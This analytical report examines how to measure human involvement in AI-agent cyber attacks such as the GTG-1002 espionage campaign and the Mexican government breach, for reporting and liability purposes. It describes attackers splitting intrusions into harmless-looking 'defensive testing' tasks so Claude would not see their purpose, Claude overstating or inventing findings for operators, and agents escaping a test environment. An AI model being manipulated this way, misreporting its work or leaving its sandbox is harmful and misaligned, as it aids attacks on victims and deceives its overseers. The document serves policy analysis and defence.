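# Measuring human involvement in AI-run cyber operations, and using it as a threshold for reporting and liability

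## People and software in a cyber operation

A cyber operation is a planned series of actions on other people's computer systems, from choosing a target to taking data or causing damage. For decades people ran most such operations by hand, with tools that each did one job. Attackers now also use AI agents, which are AI models that choose one action after another towards a goal and carry them out with connected tools. In November 2026 the FBI warned that criminals had been using one open-source agent framework since at least August to automate several phases of their intrusions, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). The targets included financial firms, government bodies and technology companies.

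Reports on these operations often give a figure for how much of the work the AI did. The best-known figure, 80 to 90 percent, comes from a campaign that the AI company Anthropic attributed in November 2025 to a Chinese state-sponsored group, as Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* recounts. Such a figure may be good enough to describe a danger, but a legislator who wants to use it to decide who must notify an authority or pay for the harm needs to know which decisions it covers and who made them.

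### The phases of an operation

Security analysts divide an operation into phases. Researchers at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin set out the standard division, the "kill chain", in 2010, and *Automating Cyber Attacks* (Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues, 2020) describes a version with six steps. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a more detailed list of fifteen goals an attacker may have at a given moment. Real attackers combine steps and return to earlier ones, so the order is only approximate, but it is accurate enough to show where in an operation decisions are made.

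First, someone chooses whom to attack and why. Attackers who will infect anyone they can reach largely skip this step. MITRE's list has no separate entry for choosing a target. The closest is reconnaissance, which MITRE describes as gathering information that can support targeting. A tally based on that list could therefore include every technical step of an operation but omit the decision to attack a particular organisation.

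During reconnaissance, the attacker collects details of the target's staff, machines and defences. Software has done much of this since the late 1990s, when the free network scanner nmap appeared, and most devices on the internet are now scanned constantly. Running another scan takes little judgement and matters less than deciding which of the weaknesses found is worth trying to exploit.

The intrusion begins when the attacker gains entry. The attacker may exploit a software flaw, trick an employee, or go through a supplier the target trusts, and the route also affects who else gets hurt. In 2017 the Russian attack known as NotPetya reached its first victims through the automatic updates of a tax program widely used in Ukraine, which exposed all of the program's users.

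Once inside, the attacker moves from machine to machine towards whatever is valuable, deciding how far to go and whether to stop at systems that belong to somebody else or that people's safety depends on. The attacker then chooses what data to collect, such as a company's designs or its employees' medical files. In the last phase, the attacker copies the data out, encrypts it, alters it or destroys it. This step is usually the hardest to undo, so one approval here can matter more than a thousand at the scanning stage.

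Throughout the later phases of an operation, most attackers maintain a communication channel, known as command and control, with the code they have planted. While the channel works, a person can redirect the operation or call it off. If the code has fixed instructions and no such channel, its author cannot control it after release.

### Agents, scaffolds and operators

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it those tools, stores its memory and passes work from one step to the next. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes how the Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used a scaffold to split the intrusion into small tasks, each resembling ordinary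 security work. Whoever writes a scaffold makes some decisions before the operation starts, including where the agent has to stop and ask a person.

An approval point is a stop where the agent waits until a person allows it to go on. The operator is the person or group that sets the agent's goal and runs it, as distinct from the company that developed the model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses "operator" more narrowly. It ranks agents by the role left to the user, and the user is an operator only at the lowest level of autonomy, where the user directs everything and the agent helps on request. At successively higher levels, the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work; a consultant, who advises while the agent leads; an approver, whom the agent asks only in what *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) calls "specified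 risk scenarios"; and an observer, who can only monitor. A hacker who gives the agent one instruction and then leaves it unattended is at most an observer on that scale, but is still the operator in the sense used here.

Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI, because agents increasingly take orders from other agents. An approval recorded in a log is therefore not evidence of human involvement until someone establishes that a person gave it.

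Older terms classify the same arrangements by the person's place in a loop of decision and action. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action of a given kind. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, but a person can watch and stop it. With a human out of the loop, the person neither approves the system's actions nor supervises them. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, describes a similar range, from applications that cannot act further without a user's confirmation, through ones whose decisions people can correct and override, to "human-out-of-the-loop" applications.

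These terms describe single kinds of action better than whole operations, since an agent may be free to scan but need permission to delete. People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default for approval of every action. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share passed 40 percent by the 750th session. Over a similar span of experience, users went from interrupting 5 percent of the agent's turns to interrupting around 9 percent. Anthropic reads this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which would be a move from in the loop to on the loop. That is plausible, but the interruption rate does not show whether users were watching the turns they did not interrupt. The users were also mostly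 writing software, and attackers may supervise their agents differently.

### Automation, autonomy in use and capability

When a report calls an attack "autonomous", the word may mean that the attack ran without a person (automation), that the operator left much of this attack to the agent (autonomy in use), or that the agent could have carried out the attack by itself if allowed to (capability).

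Cyber operations can be automated without AI. In 1986 an intruder in Hanover broke into American military and university computers by hand, over months, trying common account names and passwords such as "guest". Buchanan and colleagues put his success rate at upwards of 5 percent. Two years later a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from one machine to the next and disabled more than 2,000 computers in 15 hours. The student chose to release the worm but could not control it afterwards. When he realised what was happening, he tried to warn system administrators, but his warnings could not get through, according to an article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

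Later worms did far more harm on the same principle. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of economic damage in 2017 and NotPetya about $10 billion. WannaCry stopped after seven hours because its code happened to contain a kill switch. NotPetya's creators meant to confine the damage to Ukraine but failed. A percentage-of-actions count, which divides the AI's actions by those of people and AI together, does not measure how either attack spread, because neither people nor AI did the copying. The AI's share alone is therefore not enough to identify attacks that nobody can call back. Concerns about AI involvement and uncontrolled spread have begun to overlap. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* describes a laboratory worm from June 2026 that uses AI models to decide its next step.

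An agent's autonomy in use depends as much on the person as on the software. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent's designers intend it to work without its user, and treat it as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator may have a lot if it runs all day in the background unchecked. Researchers do not always separate autonomy from capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists three bases on which they grade autonomy: the agent's task performance, the agent's role and the user's role. The first is close to a measure of capability.

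Anthropic's data give some idea of the gap between how much models can do alone and how much users let them do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, by contrast, even the 99.9th percentile of uninterrupted work was about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing the figures directly, because METR's measures how long a person would need and the Claude Code figure measures how long the model ran. The trend in Claude Code is better evidence of the gap. The longest runs nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026 without jumping when a new model came out, so changes in the model don't fully explain why users were leaving more to the agent.

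Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* in February that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish. They explained this lack of reported use by limits in capability, because agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing autonomous multi-agent frameworks that attackers had. One of them found and exploited software flaws with no human intervention, according to Kumari in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*. However, Google inferred from activity on the server that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, so a person may well have chosen the kind of victim.

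### Which person is "the human"

The human in "human involvement" can be any of at least five parties: the operator, the model's developer, the company that deploys the agent as a product, an evaluator running a test, or the victim's defenders.

Suppose a man rents a security-testing agent that a small software company built on another firm's model. He tells it to get patient records from some dental chain in his region. The agent picks a chain, enters through a forgotten remote-access account and works its way to the server that holds the records. The scaffold requires approval at only one point, before any data leaves the victim's network. The man reads a three-line summary and clicks to allow the copying. Overnight, an analyst at the software company sees an alert about unusual traffic from the man's account, looks at it for a minute and lets the activity continue. The model developer's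 automatic filter passes every request. An administrator at the dental chain notices a strange login and closes the remote-access account, but the agent already has another.

| Person meant | What that person decided | Place in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The goal and the removal of the records, but not which chain to attack | Out of it for the target, in it for the removal |
| Deploying company's analyst | To let the account run | On it |
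| Model developer's staff | Nothing during the operation | Out of it |
| Victim's administrator | To close one account | No control over the agent, some over its success |

The developer could report an intrusion in which none of its staff took part, while a prosecutor could say that a person approved the theft, and both would be accurate.

Suppose the same actions happen in a test. An evaluator at the developer sets the goal, believing the dental chain is a mock-up, and a badly configured network lets the agent reach a real one. The evaluator is then also the operator, but never meant to attack anyone, and no person chose the real victim. This is plausible, since Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents left their testing environment and got into systems of the AI platform Hugging Face.

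### Three uses of a measure

People want a measure of human involvement for three jobs: to describe a threat, to trigger a report, and to allocate liability.

Of the uses for such a measure, description tolerates the most error, because an analyst can work from estimates months later and average over many cases. The article in Just Security, for example, defines "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" as those that could carry out alone operations that now take roughly tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. A defence ministry can use that definition for planning. But it describes what agents are capable of, so it doesn't help with the dental chain case, which depends on what a man left an agent to do on a particular night.

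Averages have a similar weakness. Anthropic used its own model to classify a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents, and estimated that 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way and that 0.8 percent were irreversible. These estimates are useful for understanding how customers use agents, but they can't establish whether a person was involved in a particular irreversible call.

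A reporting threshold requires someone to notify an authority, usually within a short time, so that person must be able to tell whether the threshold has been met. The dental chain can see logins and traffic but not the approval screen on the attacker's computer. The developer can see requests to its model, but Anthropic concedes that a customer's agent may have human review at a later stage that the company cannot observe. Irregular adds that an operator can spread the work over several providers, each of which sees only a harmless-looking fragment. If reporting depended on the human share of the decisions, these parties would need a fact that none of them has in the first days and that they may never have.

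Liability requires proof about a named party, who will have every reason to dispute it or to arrange matters in advance to avoid liability. If approving an action makes the person who clicks responsible for it, a deploying company gains by adding approval points, even if its customers approve everything without checking. An operator gains by removing them if the absence of a human decision counts in his favour, but it is not obvious that it should. An analyst describing a threat would call an agent that picks its own victims more autonomous than one that does not. If the operator argues that he never chose the dental chain, a court could blame him less, or it could hold that sending out an agent to choose victims was itself the wrong.

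## What a percentage of actions counts, and where it misleads

The figure of 80 to 90 percent is Anthropic's estimate for the GTG-1002 campaign, from *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The report also describes two stages of the campaign in enough detail to measure human involvement in other ways. Depending on the measure, people did as little as 1 percent of the work or made every decision that Anthropic calls critical.

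### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code. Over the next ten days it traced how far the activity went, banned the accounts it found and notified affected organisations. It concluded that the Chinese group GTG-1002 had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, but that independent researchers disputed the account because it came without technical traces they could check.

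The scaffold split each intrusion into small tasks, assigned them to several instances of Claude, and tracked the results over days. It also gave Claude Code ordinary security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. The operators presented the tasks as defensive testing for a security firm, so Claude worked on each one without the context that would have revealed its purpose.

Each campaign began when a person entered a target. Claude then mapped the target's systems and looked for weaknesses, often in several organisations at once. When it found a promising weakness, it wrote code to exploit it, tested the code and wrote up the results for a person, who decided whether to go ahead. Once inside, Claude collected login details, worked out which systems each one opened and searched databases for anything valuable. A person then decided what to take and keep. Claude also documented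 the operation as it went, which allowed one operator to take over from another. Anthropic found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams.

In a shorter web announcement under the same title, Anthropic estimated that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The full report names several of them: approving the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, approving the use of stolen login details to move through the network, and deciding what data to take and keep. A human was therefore in the loop for these actions, and at most on the loop for the scanning and sorting between them.

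It is less clear how much the approvals controlled. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude tested its code against the target before anyone approved the exploitation. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude copied account details, created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results before a person reviewed anything. MITRE's entry on the campaign treats the extracted data as staged for removal, with a person approving a summary before the data left. But neither Anthropic nor MITRE mentions a person approving the hidden account.

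The person approving a step also relied on Claude for the facts. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, for instance by claiming to have login details that did not work. An operator who believed a false report still made a decision, but with bad information. Checking every claim would have been extra human work, which may not appear in Anthropic's examples.

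### A percentage of what

Anthropic wrote that the AI carried out "approximately 80 to 90 percent of all tactical work independently". It inferred this from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. It did not publish the number of requests or explain what it counted as a piece of tactical work, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation. The range is also wider than it looks, since the AI does four times as much as people do at 80 percent and nine times as much at 90 percent.

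The word "tactical" seems to exclude decisions about targets and aims, and Anthropic describes people's role as strategic. If the count leaves out strategic decisions, an operator could make all of them without changing the percentage. Anthropic then estimates people's engagement at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". The two ranges add up to 100 percent, as if they were shares of the same total, but total effort should include the strategic decisions that tactical work leaves out. It might also include the time the group spent building its scaffold, which could be a lot of human work that a count of actions during the operation would not include.

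Later accounts again changed which activities the percentage covered. In its web announcement, Anthropic wrote that the AI performed 80 to 90 percent of "the campaign". The next day, SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) applied the figure to the "intrusion lifecycle", from reconnaissance to preparing the data for removal. PC Gamer's headline, *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, applied it to the whole campaign. VentureBeat kept the original "tactical operations", while MITRE left out the percentage and wrote of "minimal human involvement". A reader who learns that AI performed most of the campaign could reasonably assume that it helped choose the victims, although Anthropic reports that people chose them.

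The web announcement also misstated the request rate as thousands per second. Anthropic corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. The full report has the lower rate, so the error probably did not affect the estimate of 80 to 90 percent. A person could not type or read each request even at several per second, which is good evidence that people did not supervise individual actions, though it does not show what they decided between bursts of activity.

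An espionage group and a lone researcher can arrive at the same percentage even when their work has little else in common. Check Point Research mentions a researcher who found a 13-year-old flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs. He credited Claude with roughly 80 percent of the work and attributed the rest to his own refinement.

### Steps, minutes and decisions

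Anthropic illustrates two stages of the campaign by listing what Claude and the operator each did and how long each took. In the break-in, Claude works for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the database theft, Claude works for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

A reader can calculate the AI's share by counting the steps in these lists. In the break-in, Claude performs 14 steps and the operator performs two, reviewing the findings and approving the exploitation, so the AI's share is 14/16, or 87.5 percent. In the database theft, Claude performs nine steps and the operator performs two, so the AI's share is 9/11, or 82 percent. Both results fall within Anthropic's range, but Anthropic does not say that it counted this way, and the match may be a coincidence. Anthropic also groups Claude's 14 break-in steps into five tasks. Counting tasks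 instead of steps lowers the AI's share to 5/7, or 71 percent, for the same events.

People's share is smaller when measured by working time. In the break-in, it was lowest if the shortest review, 2 minutes, went with the longest run, 4 hours. That gives 2/(2 + 240), or 0.8 percent. It was highest, at 14 percent, if the longest review, 10 minutes, went with the shortest run, 1 hour. In the database theft, the share ranged from 1.4 percent (5 minutes of review and a 6-hour run) to 14 percent (20 minutes and 2 hours). If short reviews went with short runs and long reviews with long runs, people's share was between 3 and 5 percent in both examples.

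Time is also hard to count when agents run at the same time, as they did for GTG-1002. Suppose ten instances of a model work in parallel for four hours each, and the operator spends ten minutes on a single approval. If an analyst counts the four hours once, the operator's share of the time is 10/(10 + 240), or 4 percent. If the analyst adds up the hours of all ten instances, the operator's share for the same approval is 10/(10 + 2,400), or 0.4 percent.

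People made all of the decisions that Anthropic calls critical, but this is nearly circular, because Anthropic identifies those decisions by where people intervened. Claude also made choices that affected the victims, such as which systems to treat as valuable, which login details to try on them and how to rank the stolen data. To avoid this circularity, someone would have to list an operation's important decisions before asking who made them, and Anthropic's report does not contain such a list.

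| Measure | People's share in GTG-1002 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate of total effort | 10–20% |
| Steps, in the two examples | 12.5% and 18% |
| Tasks, in the break-in | 29% |
| Working time, in the two examples | about 1–14% |
| Decisions that Anthropic calls critical | 100% |

### How the formula behaves

The formula for a percentage-of-actions count is:

AI share = AI actions / (AI actions + human actions)

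Suppose an agent carries out 160 actions in an operation and its operator carries out 40. The AI's share is 160/200, or 80 percent. The operator's 40 actions include choosing the victim and approving both the break-in and the removal of data. If the agent also runs 1,840 automated scans that find nothing, its share rises to 2,000/2,040, or 98 percent, although the operator's actions haven't changed.

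Next, someone changes the scaffold so that it asks for a click before each of the agent's 2,000 actions, and the operator clicks every time without reading. His count rises to 2,040 actions, and the AI's share falls to 2,000/4,040, or about 50 percent. By this measure he now does half the work instead of almost none, although he exercises no more judgement than before.

| Version of the operation | AI actions | Human actions | AI share |
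|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| With 1,840 more scans | 2,000 | 40 | 98% |
| With the scans and a click for every AI action | 2,000 | 2,040 | about 50% |
| Original, but the agent makes the three main decisions | 163 | 37 | 81.5% |

The last row is the most worrying for using the percentage as a threshold. The agent picks the victim, decides to break in and decides to remove the data, while the operator does only minor work. This is the largest change in who controls the operation, but it moves the share by just 1.5 points, compared with 18 for the useless scans.

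The percentage also depends heavily on what investigators count as one action. The agent might start all 1,840 scans with a single command. If investigators count commands, the agent has 161 actions and its share stays at about 80 percent, but if they count scans, its share is 98 percent. GTG-1002 used standard scanning tools, so anyone trying to reproduce Anthropic's figure would have to make this choice.

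An analyst could give important actions more weight, for example by counting the choice of a victim as equal to 500 scans. The percentage would then depend on the weights, and to set them the analyst would first have to judge how much each decision matters. An unweighted count also depends on such a judgment, because it treats every action as equally important.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

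Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 to break into at least nine Mexican government bodies. These included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute and Monterrey's water utility, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). The company Gambit Security uncovered the breach and recovered the attacker's files. Live Science reports that the stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records, and that Gambit first described the case on 24 February 2026 and published a technical report on 10 April. Mexican authorities denied the breach, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), but the OECD's monitor classed it as an incident in which harm had occurred.

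The recovered files allow actual counts, which Anthropic did not publish for GTG-1002. Check Point Research reports that the attacker sent 1,088 prompts and the AI ran 5,317 commands over 34 sessions, or about five commands per prompt. If each prompt counts as one human action and each command as one AI action, the AI's share is 5,317/6,405, or 83 percent.

This percentage falls within Anthropic's range for GTG-1002, but investigators described the two cases very differently. Anthropic wrote that GTG-1002 carried out its attack largely without human intervention, while Gambit called the Mexican breach "a hybrid, human-directed operation" (quoted in Miranda, 2026, *USMCA in the age of AI*). The two percentages are too similar to explain the difference. Both descriptions may still be fair, since a prompt can be a detailed order or just "continue".

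A figure of about three-quarters also circulates for the Mexican case. If it means the AI's share of all commands run on the victims' systems, then the AI's 5,317 commands were part of a total of about 7,090, and people ran the other 1,770 or so themselves or with other tools. Xcitium's *Claude AI and Critical Infrastructure* instead reports that remote commands made up 75 percent of Claude Code's output. On that reading, the figure doesn't measure human involvement, because it would be the same however many commands people ran themselves.

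The water utility is the clearest example of the AI influencing the choice of target. Gambit asked Dragos, which specialises in securing industrial systems, to help investigate that intrusion. For *AI in the Breach*, Dragos' analysts examined more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server that connected the office network to systems for monitoring and controlling the utility's equipment. Dragos concluded that the attacker had not previously aimed to reach industrial systems and showed no real knowledge of them. Claude recognised what the server was for, rated it as a valuable target and looked for a way in. It then ran an automated password-guessing attack, which failed. Dragos saw no evidence that the attacker had reached the industrial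 systems.

GTG-1002's operators supplied their own targets. In Monterrey, the AI suggested targeting a server inside the victim's network that the attacker had apparently not considered, and a successful attack on it could have disrupted a public service. In a percentage-of-actions count, recognising that server might be one action among thousands. The AI's failed guesses could count as one action or as a great many, and counting them separately would raise the AI's share even though they failed.

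Dragos does not mention anyone approving the attempt on the server, but the attacker worked with Claude through prompts and replies, so he may well have agreed to it. If he did, the AI proposed the target and a person accepted it, and assigning the whole decision to either would be misleading.

Suggestions of this kind seem to have been common during the breach. Claims Journal quotes Gambit's Curtis Simpson as saying that the AI's reports identified which internal targets the operator should attack next, and VentureBeat describes the attackers asking Claude where else the data might be. GPT-4.1 also analysed stolen data, and its output went into the instructions for new Claude sessions. If the attacker pasted that output into a prompt, the prompt would count as a human action even though a model had supplied the content.

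Counting prompts can also understate human involvement. Early in the operation, the attacker gave Claude standing instructions that every later session inherited. According to Check Point Research, after the attack reached a civil registry server, Claude took further steps that no prompt had requested but that fit those instructions. The attacker had partly decided on these steps days or weeks earlier. The instructions influenced many later AI actions but count as only one of the 1,088 prompts.

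### Number of techniques and level of risk

Even a crude count could help analysts if more AI activity usually meant a more dangerous attacker. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, tested a related idea on 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They selected accounts with enough detail to classify, summarised each one's activity and matched it to MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 attacker goals then listed in the catalogue.

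They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm the user requested, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that someone who had built working malware would receive a score even if there was no known victim. They treat the score as a measure of how concerning a case is, not as a prediction of whether an attack will succeed.

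The number of different techniques in an account correlated only weakly with its risk score (r = 0.27), accounting for roughly 7 percent of the variation in scores. The users' technical skill had a similarly weak correlation (r = 0.28) with the rest of the score after Guru and colleagues removed skill from it.

GTG-1002 used 30 techniques and received the maximum score of 100. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's score mainly to its scaffold, which let Claude chain techniques and decide what to do next. MITRE's catalogue had no entry for that ability, so a count of techniques could not include it.

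The kind of technique an account used was more informative than the number of techniques. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used AI to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network, and this activity made up 0.7 percent of all observations. Yet it was the strongest marker of high risk of any technique. These accounts had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. An action this rare would have almost no effect on a percentage-of-actions count.

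The study's scoring gives high weight to techniques such as moving through a network, so some of the association between those techniques and high scores comes from the scoring itself. The study also covers only what people used AI for, not what they did by hand, so nobody can use it to calculate the AI's share of an operation. It is direct evidence against judging attackers by the number of techniques they use, but only indirect evidence against judging them by the AI's percentage of actions.

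### What the percentage is still good for

The AI's share of actions is a reasonable first indication of labour saved. If an operator needs 40 actions for an operation that used to take him 200, he has time to run others alongside it, much as GTG-1002's operators pursued several targets in parallel. But an AI share of 80 percent does not mean that the operator saved 80 percent of the labour, because the agent may run scans no person would have bothered with or waste hours on login details that turn out to be useless. Comparing the operator's hours with the hours people need for a similar operation without AI would be more reliable. Anthropic says only that the work would have taken a human team "vast amounts of time".

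Analysts can also use the count to study speed if they know how long the actions took. An 80 percent share could describe 160 AI actions in an hour or in a month. At several actions a second, defenders can assume that nobody is reading each result before the next action begins. Other timings are often more useful to defenders because they help them judge how quickly a security team has to react. In the Mexican breach, Claude identified the link to industrial systems within hours of getting access to the office network, and it turned a basic program for controlling planted code into a much more capable one within two days.

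The percentage is best used to follow a trend, provided that analysts keep the same counting rule throughout. They have to decide whether a failed attempt counts, whether an approval click is a human action, and how to treat ordinary software that the agent starts. Dragos found one program of 17,000 lines and 49 modules that Claude had written for the Mexican attacker. Running it could count as one action or as 49. Either choice could work, but switching between them would change the percentage even if people's involvement stayed the same. Counts of how often drivers take over from self-driving test cars similarly depend on what counts as a takeover.

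Anthropic is in a good position to track whether operators are leaving more of the work to agents. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and follows reports in the same series from March, August and November 2025. The company could look for a trend by applying one rule to comparable cases across the series.

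Changes in detection could still distort the trend. Guru and colleagues found that the median number of techniques was 16 in both halves of their study year, while the proportion of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5 to 56.1 percent. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. Similarly, a company that got better at detecting automated activity would probably catch more of the highly automated operations, and the average AI share it measured would rise even if attackers' methods had not changed.

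It would also help if companies published the numbers of AI and human actions behind each percentage. Readers could then see that an operator took 40 actions both when AI's share was 98 percent (2,000 AI actions) and when it was 80 percent (160 AI actions), and could ask what those 40 actions were.

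## What the driving automation levels would classify

Engineers classify driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, according to which parts of driving a system performs and which remain with a person. This is an alternative to counting actions as a way to compare a machine's part in a job with a person's. The engineering association SAE International first published the levels in January 2014, in its standard J3016, and security researchers have since applied the numbers to hacking tools.

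The current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), published in September. It keeps the six levels but describes them differently. Level 3, formerly "conditional driving automation", is now described as automated driving under defined conditions, with a person required to take over driving after an alert or an evident fault. SAE warns that these short descriptions are not the definitions.

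### The four elements of a level

The previous edition of the standard (SAE International, 2021) defined in detail the four elements that determine a feature's level. The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic, including steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres. It excludes the strategic choices of whether, when and where to travel.

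One part of that task is detecting and responding to objects and events. For example, the driver or the system has to notice a stalled lorry, recognise what it is and react. SAE lists this separately from steering and speed control because a feature can keep a car in its lane without recognising every obstacle in it.

Fallback is the response when a failure prevents the system from driving reliably, or when the car leaves the conditions the system can handle. A person can take over the driving, or either the person or the system can bring the car to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, for example on the hard shoulder. SAE calls this a minimal risk condition.

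The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a feature is designed to work. It might be motorways in fair weather and slow traffic, or a military base in daylight at up to 25 miles per hour.

| Level | Steering and speed | Detecting and responding to events | Fallback | Design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
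| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

In practice, the levels differ in what the person in the driving seat may stop doing. At Level 2 she has to supervise all the time. At Level 3 she can look away but must respond when the car asks her to take over. At Level 4 she can go to sleep. *Levels of Automation*, a summary by the American road-safety agency NHTSA, describes her role at that level as "you ride".

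### Why a level is not a share of the driving

The Queensland Government's *Journey to driverless cars* describes Level 3 cars as driving themselves some of the time, Level 4 most of the time and Level 5 all of the time. This description mistakenly treats the levels as rough percentages of driving time.

Suppose a woman drives 50 kilometres to work. A Level 2 feature steers and controls the speed for 48 kilometres of motorway while she watches the road, as the feature requires. At the office, a Level 4 feature parks the car over the last 200 metres after she has got out. The Level 4 feature has the higher level because it doesn't need her at all, even though it covered only 0.4 percent of the distance and the Level 2 feature covered 96 percent.

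A higher level does not mean better technology. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. SAE rejects fractional levels such as 2.5 because they would make it unclear who is responsible for which part of the driving.

The manufacturer assigns the level, based on how it designed the feature and what it tells users to do. SAE's 2021 edition states that no set of tests can conclusively establish a level. If the user of a Level 3 feature falls asleep, her role is still to be ready to take over, and the feature is still Level 3.

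A person's behaviour can depart far from the assigned role. In October 2025, a driver in China who was using an assistance feature let go of the wheel for about 13 seconds, and the car hit a stalled trailer, killing a family of three, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. The feature's level would have been the same if the driver had been paying attention. Likewise, a level for a hacking agent could record that its operator was supposed to check the agent's findings, but not whether the operator read them.

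Human help does not necessarily lower a vehicle's level. Driverless vehicles at Levels 4 and 5 often have remote assistants, people who advise them when they get stuck. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published guidance on training these assistants in August 2026 (AVSC, 2026). In one of SAE's examples, a Level 4 vehicle stops in front of an object that seems too large to drive over. An assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to go on. The vehicle remains at Level 4 because it is still doing all the driving.

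### The standard's legal force

J3016 has no legal force of its own. Its levels largely follow a German classification from a study of the legal consequences of vehicle automation, but SAE calls them "technical rather than legal", as it did in its early summary *Automated Driving*. Use of the standard is voluntary. A feature is not unsafe or in breach of anything merely because it does not meet the definition of Level 4, and the 2026 edition states that the document is not a safety standard. SAE also cautions that words such as "driver" and "operator" can mean something different in law.

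Legislators and regulators can still give the levels legal consequences. SAE expected this, and listed helping to settle the scope of laws as one of the standard's purposes. American regulators have used the levels to decide which crashes companies must report. In August 2026 China released a mandatory safety standard for autonomous driving systems (China Daily, *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems*, 2026). In such cases the duty comes from the regulator, which has to decide what a company owes at each level and why. Legislators who copied the levels into a law on cyber operations would still have to make those decisions.

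### A translation into cyber operations

Each element of J3016 has a rough counterpart in a cyber operation:

| Driving | Cyber operation |
|---|---|
| Steering and speed | Running commands on the target's systems |
| Detecting and responding to events | Noticing a failed login, a new server or a defender, and changing course |
| Fallback | Dealing with a failure, such as a lost connection or a closed account |
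| Operational design domain | The systems that the agent is authorised to enter |
| Destination | The victim and the purpose of the attack |

The driving levels translate best to a penetration test, in which a security firm attacks a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. Suppose a hospital hires a firm to test its billing system but not its patient monitors. If a tester has to watch the agent and correct its mistakes, the arrangement resembles Level 2. If she can do other work but must take over when the agent reports a problem, it resembles Level 3. If the agent can respond to any failure by safely ending the test on its own, it resembles Level 4. The hospital can use the level to decide whether to require someone to stay at the keyboard.

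Even here, authorised scope is a poor match for a design domain. A design domain describes where a feature is built to work, and SAE expects Level 3 and 4 features to detect the limits of their domain and not operate outside them. A contract does not limit where an agent can work, and the agent might work just as well on the patient monitors as on the billing system. OpenAI's agents, for example, could still operate after they left their testing environment in July 2026.

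Under SAE's definition, a car that could drive anywhere but stays inside the United States for legal reasons can still count as Level 5, even if its software enforces the border. By the same reasoning, an agent able to attack any network could be Level 5 even if it had permission to enter only one hospital's billing system. Permission might therefore not affect the level at all, although it often separates a security test from a crime.

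### Where the translation fails for attacks

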